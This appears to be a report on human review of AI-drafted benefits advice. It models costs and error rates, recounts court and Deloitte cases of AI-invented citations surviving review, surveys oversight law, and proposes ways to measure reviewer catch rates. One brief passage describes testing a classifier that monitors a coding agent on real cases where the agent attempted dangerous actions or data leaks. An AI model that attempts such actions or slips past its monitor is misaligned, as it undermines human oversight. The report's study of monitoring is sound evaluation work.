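Waiting for a check could harm some users, but none of the studies described here measured how often a delayed answer caused harm. Sending urgent answers without review may not solve the problem, because the most urgent messages may also be the ones that most need a check. Most of the harmful drafts in the study by Chen and colleagues misjudged how urgent the situation was.

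People may also stop using the service, or take their question to a chatbot whose answers nobody checks. No study described here counted users who gave up waiting for a reviewed answer. The closest measured evidence is from Claude Code, where many users have switched off permission prompts. Those users kept using the product, so this does not show how many people would leave an advice service.

Review can increase the total number of wrong answers if it drives enough users to an unchecked alternative. Suppose 4% of the charity's unreviewed answers are wrong, compared with 10% of an unchecked chatbot's. If advisers catch a third of the errors and never make a correct answer wrong, users who stay get wrong answers 2.7% of the time. Once more than about 18% of users leave for the chatbot, users overall get more wrong answers than if the charity had sent everything out unreviewed. If advisers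 catch 90% of errors, that threshold rises to about 38%.

### A staffing budget for the payslip service

Suppose the charity sends 1,000 answers a day, of which 4% are wrong, and pays advisers £24 an hour. An adviser might check an answer in two minutes if the payslip is already beside the draft, half the time assumed earlier. Checking every answer would then take about 33 hours of adviser time a day.

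The alternative is to check the riskiest 20% of answers, which as before contain 70% of the errors. The first two columns of the table assume a catch rate of one third. The last column assumes that advisers catch 60% if they spend three times as long on each answer.

| | All 1,000, two minutes each | Riskiest 200, two minutes each | Riskiest 200, six minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours a day | 33.3 | 6.7 | 20 |
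| Cost a day | £800 | £160 | £480 |
| Errors caught | 13.3 | 9.3 | 16.8 |
| Errors missed | 26.7 | 30.7 | 23.2 |
| Cost per error caught | £60 | £17 | £29 |

The last few errors cost more to catch than the average of £60. Extending the two-minute check from the riskiest 200 answers to the other 800 costs £640 a day and catches four more errors, at £160 each. The charity would do better to spend some of that money on slower checks of the risky answers, provided the extra time raises the catch rate to 60%. Checking a random 20% of answers costs £60 per error caught, the same as checking everything.

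False corrections widen the gap in cost per error removed. If advisers introduce errors into 1% of the correct answers they read, checking everything removes fewer than four errors a day on balance, at more than £210 each. The two-minute check of the riskiest fifth of answers removes between seven and eight a day, at about £21 each.

The budget also depends on how fast advisers can work. Dutch clinicians took 153 seconds to read a message and edit a usable draft. At that speed, rather than two minutes a message, checking everything would take 42.5 hours a day instead of 33. Even 33 hours would require six advisers if each can review for six hours a day. They would be busy 93% of the time, which would cause long queues at peak hours, so the charity would probably need a seventh.

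As the model makes fewer errors, each error caught costs more. If the error rate falls to 1% and reviewers still catch one third of errors, checking every letter costs £240 per error caught. If Anthropic's policy requires the charity to check every letter, the charity could still use the risk score to decide which letters get six minutes and which get two.

### When a delay is worth accepting

A user who has to wait until the afternoon for a letter knows about the delay and can plan around it or call the charity, but she may not find out that a letter is wrong until the benefits office asks her to repay £800. At 20p per delayed letter, 4,000 delays cost as much as that one debt. This comparison may make the instant service look better than it is, because thousands of people can each lose 20 minutes without much trouble, while £800 may be more than one person on a low income can repay.

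The wait also gives the adviser time to phone the user about anything the payslip doesn't show. In many services, users already had to wait for an answer before language models were introduced. Patients, for example, had to wait for someone to write back, and there is little sign in the hospital logs that staff take longer to review a draft than to write a reply.

Waiting for a reviewed answer can harm users. A user may miss a deadline, sign a lease she can't afford or rely on a friend who is wrong far more than 4% of the time. While she waits she has no answer, when she could have had an unreviewed one that is 96% reliable. If review catches a third of errors, the charity delays 75 people to protect one from an error. The people with the least money and time to spare are likely to suffer most from the wait.

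Which case is stronger depends on how serious and reversible the errors are. Suppose ten users a day miss a deadline while their letters are in the queue, and half of them lose £200 as a result. The delay then costs users £1,000 a day. If a wrong letter does £50 of harm on average, because somebody usually notices in time, advisers prevent only about £670 of harm by catching 13 errors. If the average harm is £405, as it was when half of the errors went unnoticed, they prevent about £5,400, which clearly justifies both the delay and the £800 the charity pays them.

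The charity can reduce the harm from delay while keeping the check. It could ask all users at the start whether they have a deadline this week, since they can answer that more reliably than the model can, and put those letters at the front of the queue. While users wait, it could send them a general page on how to protect their claim date, since that page needs no individual review. Ten urgent letters at two minutes each would put at most 20 minutes of adviser work ahead of anyone else's letter.

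## Cases in which the human check failed, and who is held responsible

Paying for a check does not ensure that anyone carries it out. Courts, a consulting firm and leading scientific conferences have released work containing a language model's errors, even though somebody was supposed to check it first. The best-documented errors are invented references. A model asked for a court case or an article to support a point can produce a convincing one that doesn't exist. A reader can usually find out in a minute or two whether the source exists, so these errors should be far easier to catch than an error such as a misread pay period.

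### A prosecutor's draft becomes a judge's order

A court in Georgia sentenced Hannah Payne to life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, and she asked for a new trial. The prosecutor handling her request, Deborah Leslie, used AI software to write the state's briefs and a proposed order for the judge to sign, and did not verify the citations. In September 2025 the judge denied the request in an order that was largely Leslie's work. Land (2026), writing for the state's Supreme Court in *Payne v. State*, explained that at least nine of the order's citations were to cases that did not exist or did not support the point.

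The trial judge could have discovered that some of the cited cases did not exist by searching for them in a legal database. Identifying the real but irrelevant ones would have taken longer, because someone would have had to read them. In many state courts, judges commonly rely on lawyers to prepare orders, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025). This saves the judge work, but the draft may come from a lawyer who wants to win the case.

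The Supreme Court asked about the citations at a hearing in March 2026. Leslie said she did not believe they had been in her version of the order. The justices pointed out that the same cases appeared in her brief. She later identified 12 more bad citations in her trial-court briefs and withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the Supreme Court.

The court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and ordered her to take 12 extra hours of legal education. It also admonished her office, though two justices objected because they thought the elected district attorney must be able to rely on her staff. The court did not penalise the trial judge, but it reminded trial courts in general to review proposed orders carefully. It cancelled the judge's order and told the judge to issue a new one without help from either side's lawyers, so Payne had to wait longer for an answer because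 of a mistake she had no part in.

In March 2026, a California appeals court assigned responsibility differently in a dispute over a pet dog. It acknowledged that the trial court had relied on fictional cases but let the order stand. According to ABA Journal's *Appeals court upholds trial order citing fake cases*, the man who lost had himself submitted the draft containing those cases and objected much too late.

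### Drafts that skipped the review

In July 2025, a law clerk in Mississippi used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order, and the court issued the draft with errors in it. The defendants asked for corrections, and the court replaced the order three days after issuing it. In a letter to the courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025), the federal judge responsible, explained that drafts normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but that this early draft had skipped the process. Neals, another federal judge, gave almost the same account of an opinion issued that June, in which a defence lawyer found the mistakes.

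A review queue that blocks a document's release until someone records an approval would have prevented these errors. Better concentration would not have helped, because nobody had started checking. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently. The clerks must also print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. Nobody can print a case that isn't in the database, so the rule exposes invented cases even if the judge is tired. The judge also has the source next to the draft, but someone still has to read it to notice that a real case is irrelevant.

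In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for inaccurate citations in a motion, some of which AI had invented. The opposing lawyers had found the errors. Sullivan & Cromwell requires its lawyers to complete two training modules before they can use AI. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the firm admitted that its staff had not followed its AI policy and that its citation review had missed the errors.

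### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the system that penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their job-search obligations. The department wanted independent assurance that the system worked as intended. It published Deloitte's report in July 2025. In August, a journalist sent the department a list of false references that a welfare academic had noticed in the report.

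The list included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. Deloitte had cited one of them on five pages. It had also cited a real article under the wrong title to support a design principle, although, according to the journalist, the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Fortune (2025) reports that the document also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

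*Urgent response requested* (Rishniw, 2025), a collection of letters that the department later released, shows how the errors arose. Rishniw, a senior official, wrote that the department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used it to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and confirmed that this had probably contributed to the errors. To complete a citation, a model has to supply missing facts, and it can invent them.

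Deloitte's staff could have caught the false book references by checking a library catalogue, and so could the department before it published the report. The department had less reason to check, because Deloitte had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Rishniw wrote that even when Deloitte staff apologised for the errors, they did not mention AI as the cause.

Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a review of the whole report. The firm corrected the references and the summary of the court case, and maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. It also repaid A$97,587, about 22% of a contract that CFO Dive values at roughly A$440,000. The released letters do not mention a penalty for any individual.

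### Invented references at scientific conferences

Several experts usually review a paper before a scientific conference accepts it. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked the final versions of papers accepted by three machine learning conferences and one computer security conference. Their program, RefChecker, looked up each reference in several databases and searched the web for any it couldn't find. They counted an error only if the cited work did not exist or its author list was substantially wrong.

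Usually fewer than 1% of references failed. But papers have many references, and about one in 20 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS and USENIX Security conferences had at least two that were probably invented. Some award-winning papers also contained such references.

Another count of NeurIPS papers is much lower. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses data from the AI-detection company GPTZero, which found 100 invented citations in 53 of 4,841 papers, or about 1%, and had its staff confirm each one. The study also notes that three to five experts had reviewed each paper. The two counts probably differ because they use different definitions and methods, so the one-in-20 figure is less certain than the finding that invented references regularly survive review.

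The reviewers could see every reference, and NeurIPS had told them to flag invented ones, according to a conference statement quoted in the blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026). But looking up 50 references at a minute each takes most of an hour, and reviewers are mainly there to judge the research. In one large scan, RefChecker checked the references for about four US cents per paper. Software can't simply replace the reviewers, though. *HALLMARK* (2026) notes that the organisers of the ICLR conference reported a significant rate of false alarms when they screened its 2026 submissions automatically. It is more sensible to have software flag suspect references and a person confirm that they are false before anyone rejects a paper.

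The conferences mostly held authors responsible. ICLR rejected papers confirmed to contain invented references. ACL, the main association for computational linguistics, did the same and stated that accuracy is the authors' fundamental responsibility. NeurIPS was more lenient and argued that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate the research. An author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference, much as Deloitte's staff did.

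### What the cases leave out

A failure becomes public only if the error gets past the checker and somebody else finds it. If a lawyer looks up an invented case and deletes it before filing, no court writes an opinion about it. ACL's reviewers also caught many invented references before publication.

Case counts can't show how well checking works. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype*, mentions a database of court incidents that grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Suppose each entry were one error that got past a checker, and the database had them all. It would have the same 1,333 entries whether checkers had caught a third of about 2,000 errors or 90% of about 13,000. Its growth could reflect careless lawyers, wider use of AI, or more opponents who know what to look for.

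Invented references are also overrepresented because it is easy to prove that they are invented. Opposing lawyers, higher courts and academics who knew the field had a reason to look for errors, and they found nearly all of these. The charity's letters have no such reader, and a user who is told in a polite letter that she qualifies has little reason to doubt it.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial measure of how often invented references get past checks before publication. The researchers tried to match 111 million references to real publications. Some references failed to match before language models were in wide use, so they counted only the later increase as invented. They then followed 2,241 biology papers with unmatched references from the version first posted online to the journal version. The journal versions still contained 85.3% of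 the invented references.

Journal publication thus removed about 15%, which only approximates the share that reviewers caught. The true share could be higher because the sample leaves out papers that journals rejected, perhaps partly for bad references, or lower because authors may have corrected some references without prompting.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that people often blame an automated system's failure on a human who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In two of her examples, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes.

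The legal cases above fit this description poorly. Leslie chose to use the software, could have looked up every citation and had a professional duty to do so. Calling her a crumple zone would excuse ordinary carelessness. The idea fits much better for an adviser whose charity gives her 300 letters a day in a queue that doesn't show the payslips. Her name is on each approval, but she couldn't have caught most of the errors. The idea may also fit a programmer who approves a one-line command whose effects depend on a file she hasn't seen.

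In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found two faults. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that they mostly can't. By promising oversight, the policies also make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, and for agencies and suppliers to avoid responsibility. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human check works. The public would have a chance to review that case before the agency went ahead.

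Much of the evidence on language models, including the experiment in which physicians missed two thirds of faulty drafts, supports the first part of Green's argument. The second part is harder to test, because someone would have to show that an agency would have dropped or improved a system if it hadn't been able to promise human review. Green's remedy is useful whether or not the second part is true, because planted errors can provide the evidence he asks for.

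In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price object that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what the human is for. They distinguish nine roles, six of which matter most for the charity:

| Role | What the adviser would do | What she would need |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Find the wrong pay period | The payslip, time and knowledge of the rules |
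| Keeping the service going | Answer users herself when the model fails | Practice at working without it |
| Giving reasons | Explain why a user doesn't qualify | An understanding of the case, not just the draft |
| Respecting dignity | Listen to a user in difficulty | Time to talk |
| Taking responsibility | Answer for a wrong letter | Real control over what goes out |
| Slowing things down | Hold a letter back until a user has thought about it | Permission to cause a delay |

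The other three roles are preserving a job for a person, helping users deal with the system, and serving as a sign that somebody has done something about a problem. The examples and needs in the table apply the roles to the charity. An adviser can succeed in one role and fail in another, for example by treating every user with respect but approving the wrong income figure.

### What a named person can add

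Having a responsible person is useful even if that person catches only a small share of the errors. A user who gets a wrong letter can ask the adviser to explain it, give her new facts and demand a correction. The user may also be able to appeal to someone more senior. In the Payne case, the signed order, the briefs and a court with power over both made it possible to trace the bad citations and cancel the result.

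Responsibility also gives people a reason to be careful. Senator Chuck Grassley argues in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* that a judge can't blame a clerk for an order, just as a lawyer can't blame a junior colleague for a brief. A judge who could pass on the blame would have less reason to set up a proper review.

This argument works only if the person can do something about the risk. Threatening to dismiss an adviser won't help her find income that isn't in any document and that she has no time to ask about. She might instead reject many correct letters or find another job. Managers who set the number of letters per day should share responsibility, since they control how much checking is possible.

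Some evidence suggests that people review less carefully when they have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid. The consulting firm BCG warns of a similar problem when managers adopt AI to meet efficiency targets that leave no time for review. It recommends including review time in the business case from the start, even if the product then looks less profitable.

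A reject button alone doesn't give a reviewer authority. BCG describes workplaces where a reviewer has to complete tedious paperwork to show that the AI is wrong, while accepting its answer takes no effort. At the charity, an adviser should be able to stop a letter because she is unsure, without first proving that it is wrong. She also needs the payslip, the user's answers and a way to contact the user. BCG suggests showing reviewers the evidence for and against each answer.

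### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. Suppliers must also provide the system in a way that lets overseers stay aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the article calls "automation bias".

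Awareness is a modest requirement, since even the trained physicians in Qazi's first trial were susceptible to wrong advice. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It does not set a minimum review time or catch rate.

High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. A benefits office in an EU country would therefore have to comply if it used a model to assess claims. The British charity would not, because it is outside the EU and only gives advice.

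Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as benefits, credit and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### How the law tells real involvement from a formality

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to some automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

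Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to have an employee glance at each decision and then argue that the article doesn't apply. European data protection authorities rejected this tactic in their guidelines on the article. They require meaningful oversight by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision.

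Courts have also considered whether employees played a meaningful part in a decision. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam considered Uber's decisions to deactivate the accounts of drivers the company suspected of fraud. Uber argued that its staff were involved, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. The court held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. BCG describes the ruling less precisely, as a finding that lenders' decisions were effectively automated because staff relied solely on the scores. Under the ruling, an organisation can't always avoid Article 22 by passing its result to someone who nearly always follows it. If an EU benefits office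 drew as strongly on a model's assessment, the assessment could count as the decision even though an official signed the letter.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act also relaxed restrictions on many automated decisions, so the definition now mainly determines whether people get safeguards such as the right to contest the result.

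California's privacy regulations, which businesses must follow from January 2027 when they use automated technology for significant decisions such as those on lending, housing or employment, give the most practical definition. A person counts as involved only if she:

- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- reviews the output together with any other relevant information
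- has the authority to make or change the decision based on her own analysis

An adviser who approves a letter without opening the payslip would fail the second part of this test, even if she were fully qualified and free to reject the letter. Anthropic has a similar requirement that review be meaningful.

An organisation that wants to prove its reviewers are really involved needs evidence of what they do. BCG gives the example of a system that gets 20% of its answers wrong in tests, while reviewers flag only 5% of its answers in use. The gap suggests that reviewers are approving many wrong answers, unless the live cases are easier. Even reviewers who are really involved may miss many errors.

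## Turning review decisions into data for evaluation

An adviser's decisions can show the charity how often its model makes mistakes, which payslips cause trouble and whether a new version is better than the old one, but only if the review queue saves more than the letter that was sent.

### What a review record should hold

| Item | Example | Why the charity needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The payslip photograph, the user's question and her confirmed answers | To run a later version on the same case |
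| Model and prompt version | The model's exact name; prompt 14 | To avoid mixing results from different systems |
| Draft | "You earn £1,500 a month" | To see what the model got wrong |
| Final text | "You earn £1,625 a month" | To see what the user received |
| Decision | Edited | To count approvals, edits and rejections |
| Reason | Wrong pay period | To separate errors from changes of style |
| Reviewer | Adviser 7 | To compare reviewers and find unclear rules |
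| Time taken | 95 seconds, payslip opened | To spot approvals too fast for a real check |
| Why the case was selected | Random, one in ten | To estimate errors among all answers |

The *prompt* is the set of standing instructions that the charity gives the model with every case, and a small change to it can affect thousands of letters. If the software overwrites the draft when an adviser edits it, the charity loses the only evidence of the model's mistake. The last item is easy to leave out because nobody needs it at the time, but without it nobody can work out later how common errors are.

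Reviewers can pick a reason from a short list (wrong fact, wrong rule, missing question, wording, new information) in a few seconds. The "new information" option keeps the evaluation fair by separating these edits from model errors. If the adviser phones the user and learns about the Saturday job, she has to rewrite the letter even though the model read the file correctly. Evaluators can still use the case to test whether a future version generates a question about other work.

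### What approvals, edits and rejections reveal

An approval means that the adviser found nothing she had to change, or that she didn't look. A rejection is more informative, but it may reflect a wrong draft, a badly written one or an adviser's mistake. Edits are the most informative because they show where the adviser disagreed, though not how much the disagreement mattered.

Developers often summarise edits by *edit distance*, the number of characters or words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final text. Hu and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of AI-drafted patient replies, whose measures included edit distance, thumbs up or down, and counts of drafts sent, edited or rejected. Edit distance is easy to calculate, but it doesn't distinguish changes in style from corrections of errors. Changing "you qualify" to "you do not qualify" adds seven characters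 and reverses the advice, while a friendlier closing sentence might add 60 and leave the advice unchanged. If the charity chose the model version with the lowest edit distance, it could get one that imitates its advisers' sign-offs but still misreads four-weekly pay.

Comparing facts is safer. The software can check whether the income, pay period or conclusion changed between the draft and the final letter, and count those changes separately from changes in wording.

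### Building a fixed test set

To compare two versions, the charity can take a few hundred past inputs, decide the right answer for each, and run both versions on all of them. The answer key should list facts, such as "monthly income £1,625, over the limit, ask about other work", because two good letters can differ in almost every sentence.

Using the same inputs for both versions makes the comparison more precise, since neither version can get easier cases by chance. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measured this on six sets of human-scored machine translations. When two systems translated different texts instead of the same ones, the variance of the estimated difference between them rose by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. With different inputs, the charity would need correspondingly more labels to reach the same precision.

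Past failures are good candidates for the test set, but results from a set that keeps growing are hard to interpret. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes an internal marketing assistant whose releases had to pass an automatic test. Over four weeks, the main set of questions grew from 59 to 133 as the team added cases from real use, earlier failures and deliberate attacks, and the success rate drifted downwards. Maiorano plausibly attributes the decline to harder questions, but acknowledges that only a fixed set could show whether the system had become worse. The charity could keep a fixed set of questions for comparing versions and report results on newer cases separately.

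Anthropic tested Claude Code's classifier on 52 real cases, some of them actions that employees had denied. There are so few because, for each one, Claude had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody had to capture and label it. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the classifier's first stage and to choose between designs, so the classifier may do somewhat worse on new cases.

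Artificial cases are easier to collect than real ones. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to leak data, and the classifier missed 5.7% of them, compared with 17% of the real cases. The gap may exist because the two sets contain different kinds of action, but a charity that tested only on invented payslips could also underestimate how often its system makes mistakes. It should also set aside some real cases and not use them while adjusting the prompt.

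### Labels that lean towards the model

Suppose a hurried adviser approves the letter that says £1,500 a month, when the correct figure is £1,625. The adviser's automation bias has now put a wrong answer in the evaluation data, and a better version of the product that works out £1,625 will lose a mark.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how far this can distort a score. They had 410 online workers label quotations from community conversations, mostly about COVID-19 vaccination, with themes such as "mistrust" or "family and friends". Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw suggestions from a language model.

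Groups that worked without seeing GPT-4's suggested labels chose 40% of them anyway. Groups that saw the suggestions chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The researchers then graded GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so the higher score came entirely from the difference in the human labels.

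The assisted labels could also mislead someone studying the community. "Basing decisions on data" appeared four times in the unaided labels and 19 times in one assisted set.

The unaided labels were not necessarily right either. The themes were open to interpretation, people often disagreed about them, and some suggestions may have helped people notice a theme they had missed. A pay period has a definite answer, and an experienced adviser may resist a bad suggestion better than an online worker, but the physicians who let most faulty drafts through were also experts dealing with matters of fact.

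People who edit a draft tend to stay close to what they saw first, an effect called *anchoring*. An adviser who would have written a four-line letter may shorten the model's twelve lines to ten, and her final text then looks like evidence that ten lines were needed. Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, compared AI summaries of Portuguese grant applications with the reviewers' own. On a scale where 1 means practically the same content, average similarity was 0.77 for 50 past applications that reviewers had summarised without AI, and 0.99 for 11 newer ones that they summarised with the AI tool available.

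Marques and colleagues present the increase as better alignment and more standardised reviews, but it could equally mean that reviewers kept nearly all of the AI's text. A similarity of 0.99 could mean that the summary was excellent or only that nobody changed it.

Appeals in their second programme, which reimbursed home energy improvements, provide a measure that depends less on reviewers. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4% after the AI system was introduced. Other things may also have changed, and applicants rarely appeal against a mistake in their favour. But unlike a reviewer, an applicant who appeals has not started from the AI's draft. For the same reason, the charity could add the benefits office's eventual decision to its own records.

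### Correcting for which answers reviewers saw

Selective review creates a third distortion, because the answers in the queue differ from the rest. Suppose the charity's advisers check all 100 answers in which the model had low confidence, and a random 90 of the other 900:

| Group | Answers | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
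| All others | 900 | 90 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 190 | 22 | 40 |

Dividing the errors found by the answers checked gives 22/190, or 11.6%. This is the error rate in the review queue, where low-confidence answers are heavily overrepresented. To estimate the rate among all answers, the charity has to weight each checked answer by the number of answers it represents, which is one for a low-confidence answer and ten for each of the random 90. The estimate is therefore 20 + 2 × 10 = 40 wrong answers in 1,000, or 4%.

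Half of that estimate rests on two letters. If the advisers had found three errors in the random group, the estimate would have been 5%. The 95% confidence interval for two errors in 90 runs from about 0.3% to 7.8%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from roughly 2% to 9%. The advisers already check every low-confidence answer, so they can narrow this range only by reading more of the answers that look safe.

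Weighting works only if the charity knows each answer's chance of selection and every group has some chance of being selected. It can't weight letters that reached the queue because a user complained, since nobody knows how many users with wrong letters didn't complain. Those letters are useful as test cases, but the charity should leave them out of the error rate.

The unweighted figure can also mislead when the charity changes its model. If a new version reports low confidence less often, the queue may shrink and contain fewer errors, even though the model makes as many mistakes as before.

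### Estimating the errors that reviewers missed

The estimate of 4% counts only errors that advisers noticed. A team can estimate the rest by planting errors. Suppose advisers reject 30 of 1,000 real answers and, over the same period, catch 20 of 50 planted errors, or 40%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, there were about 30 ÷ 0.4 = 75 real errors, and about 45 of them went out.

That calculation assumes that:

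- the planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones
- all 30 rejected answers really were wrong
- the advisers do not recognise the planted cases or work differently because of them
- the same people check both kinds of case, with the same time and the same screen

The first assumption is the weakest. If the charity planted obvious mistakes and advisers catch only 25% of the real ones, there were 120 real errors, not 75. The estimate will also be too low if every adviser misses errors that leave no trace in the file, such as the missing Saturday job. False rejections make the estimate too high. If five of the 30 rejected answers were correct, it falls to about 63.

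Chance adds more uncertainty. With 20 catches out of 50, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 26% to 55%, which puts the number of real errors between about 55 and 114. The charity would learn that its advisers miss a large share of errors, but couldn't tell whether a new training course had raised the catch rate from 40% to 45%.

### Planting errors in a live queue

Airports already plant errors in routine work. Many X-ray machines run software called *threat image projection*, which adds the image of a weapon or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, or fails to, the machine shows that the item was fake and records the result. The screener then looks at the real bag again. This gives supervisors a continuous measure of performance and lets screeners practice with objects they might otherwise never see in their careers.

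Testing a baggage screener with an altered picture doesn't make the bag any less safe. Planting an error in a letter is riskier because the text on the adviser's screen is the product, so if the software fails, the error can reach somebody who will act on it.

The safest method is to invent the whole case, so that there is no real user to receive the letter. The queue can mark the case with a hidden code, and a separate sending program can block any letter that carries it. Every evening, the software can confirm that all the planted cases have left the queue and that none reached the outbox. It should also exclude them from the error statistics and from any data used to train a model.

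If a test case features an invented user, nobody can answer when an adviser telephones. An adviser who tries to ring the user about the pay period has passed the test, so the software should reveal that the case is a test as soon as she looks for the number. Otherwise she wastes several minutes, and advisers may learn to recognise tests by their dead telephone lines.

Altering a real draft looks more natural but carries more risk. If the charity does this, approving the altered draft must never release the letter. Whatever the adviser decides, the software should reveal the test, restore the original draft and return it to the queue for a normal check. This makes the user wait longer, which is a reason to avoid urgent cases.

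The best source of planted errors is the review record. The charity can copy the kinds of mistakes that advisers have corrected and put them into invented cases in realistic proportions. It should also include some mistakes that advisers missed and that were discovered through complaints. Otherwise, it will test only for mistakes its advisers already know how to find.

Planted errors should also stay rare. In the example above, planting 50 among 1,000 answers would raise the share of wrong letters from 7.5% to about 12%. Planting two a day for five weeks would also give 50 results, with much less effect on the advisers' expectations. The charity should compare those results with the real rejections from the same five weeks.

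Staff should know that the queue contains test cases, but not which ones they are. The results are most useful for improving the screen, the workload and the training. Managers should not use them to discipline individuals, because each person sees only a few test cases and their score would mostly reflect luck.

### Auditing a random sample

Hippocratic AI, whose voice agents telephone patients, regularly audits its live calls. In *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), the company's staff report that human experts re-checked every form field in a random 2.5% of calls, sampled to include different uses, long and short calls, and forms with many or few questions. In two periods in late 2025, the experts corrected 0.117% and 0.17% of fields. At least one field was wrong in 0.58% of calls in the first period and 0.44% in the second.

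The share of fields that were wrong rose while the share of calls with at least one wrong field fell, so either errors clustered in fewer calls or the forms became shorter. The share of calls is more useful to a patient, because she cares whether anything on her form is wrong. The share of fields is better for finding which questions cause errors.

These rates describe the whole system, including user confirmation. The system reads important values such as names and medications back to the patient and saves them only after she confirms them. The audit therefore measures the errors that remain after confirmation, which is what the charity would want to know about its own service. The auditors also found that 60% of the calls with an error went wrong because of speech recognition or the way the software was set up, and 40% because the form-filling model misread the conversation, so a better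 language model would not have fixed most of them.

The true error rates may be higher if the experts saw the recorded value before they checked the call, because they could have accepted some plausible mistakes. If they caught only a third of the errors, correcting 0.17% of fields would mean that about 0.5% were wrong. If the sampling deliberately favoured unusual calls, the results also need weighting to represent all calls.

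### A second reviewer who has not seen the draft

A *blind second review* avoids anchoring. The second adviser sees the payslip and the question, but not the model's draft or her colleague's decision. She only needs to record the monthly income, whether the user is under the limit and what else she would ask. The software then compares her answers with the draft and with the first adviser's version.

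*WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this order to build a multilingual dataset of remarks that reveal something about the speaker. Annotators gave their own judgement before they saw the model's. The model sometimes found examples that people had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. An expert later settled the disagreements. The charity could do the same, but it should also re-check some cases where everyone agreed, because any mistake that the model and the annotator share would otherwise stay in the answer key.

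Comparing the findings of two blind reviewers is another way to estimate missed errors. Suppose one finds 24 errors in a sample, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so she probably found about half of all errors, which suggests a total of 40. Together they found 32, leaving about eight that both missed. This estimate needs no planted errors, but it assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently. If neither reviewer could detect 20 of the 40 errors, as in the earlier example of two checks, the method would give an estimated total of 20.

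### When reviewers disagree

Maiorano's study tested how well people agreed about an AI system's answers. Two evaluators independently accepted or rejected 60 of the marketing assistant's answers without seeing the automatic verdict. They agreed on 50 of them, or 83%. The published agreement figures imply these counts:

| | Second evaluator accepted | Second evaluator rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator accepted | 46 | 2 |
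| First evaluator rejected | 8 | 4 |

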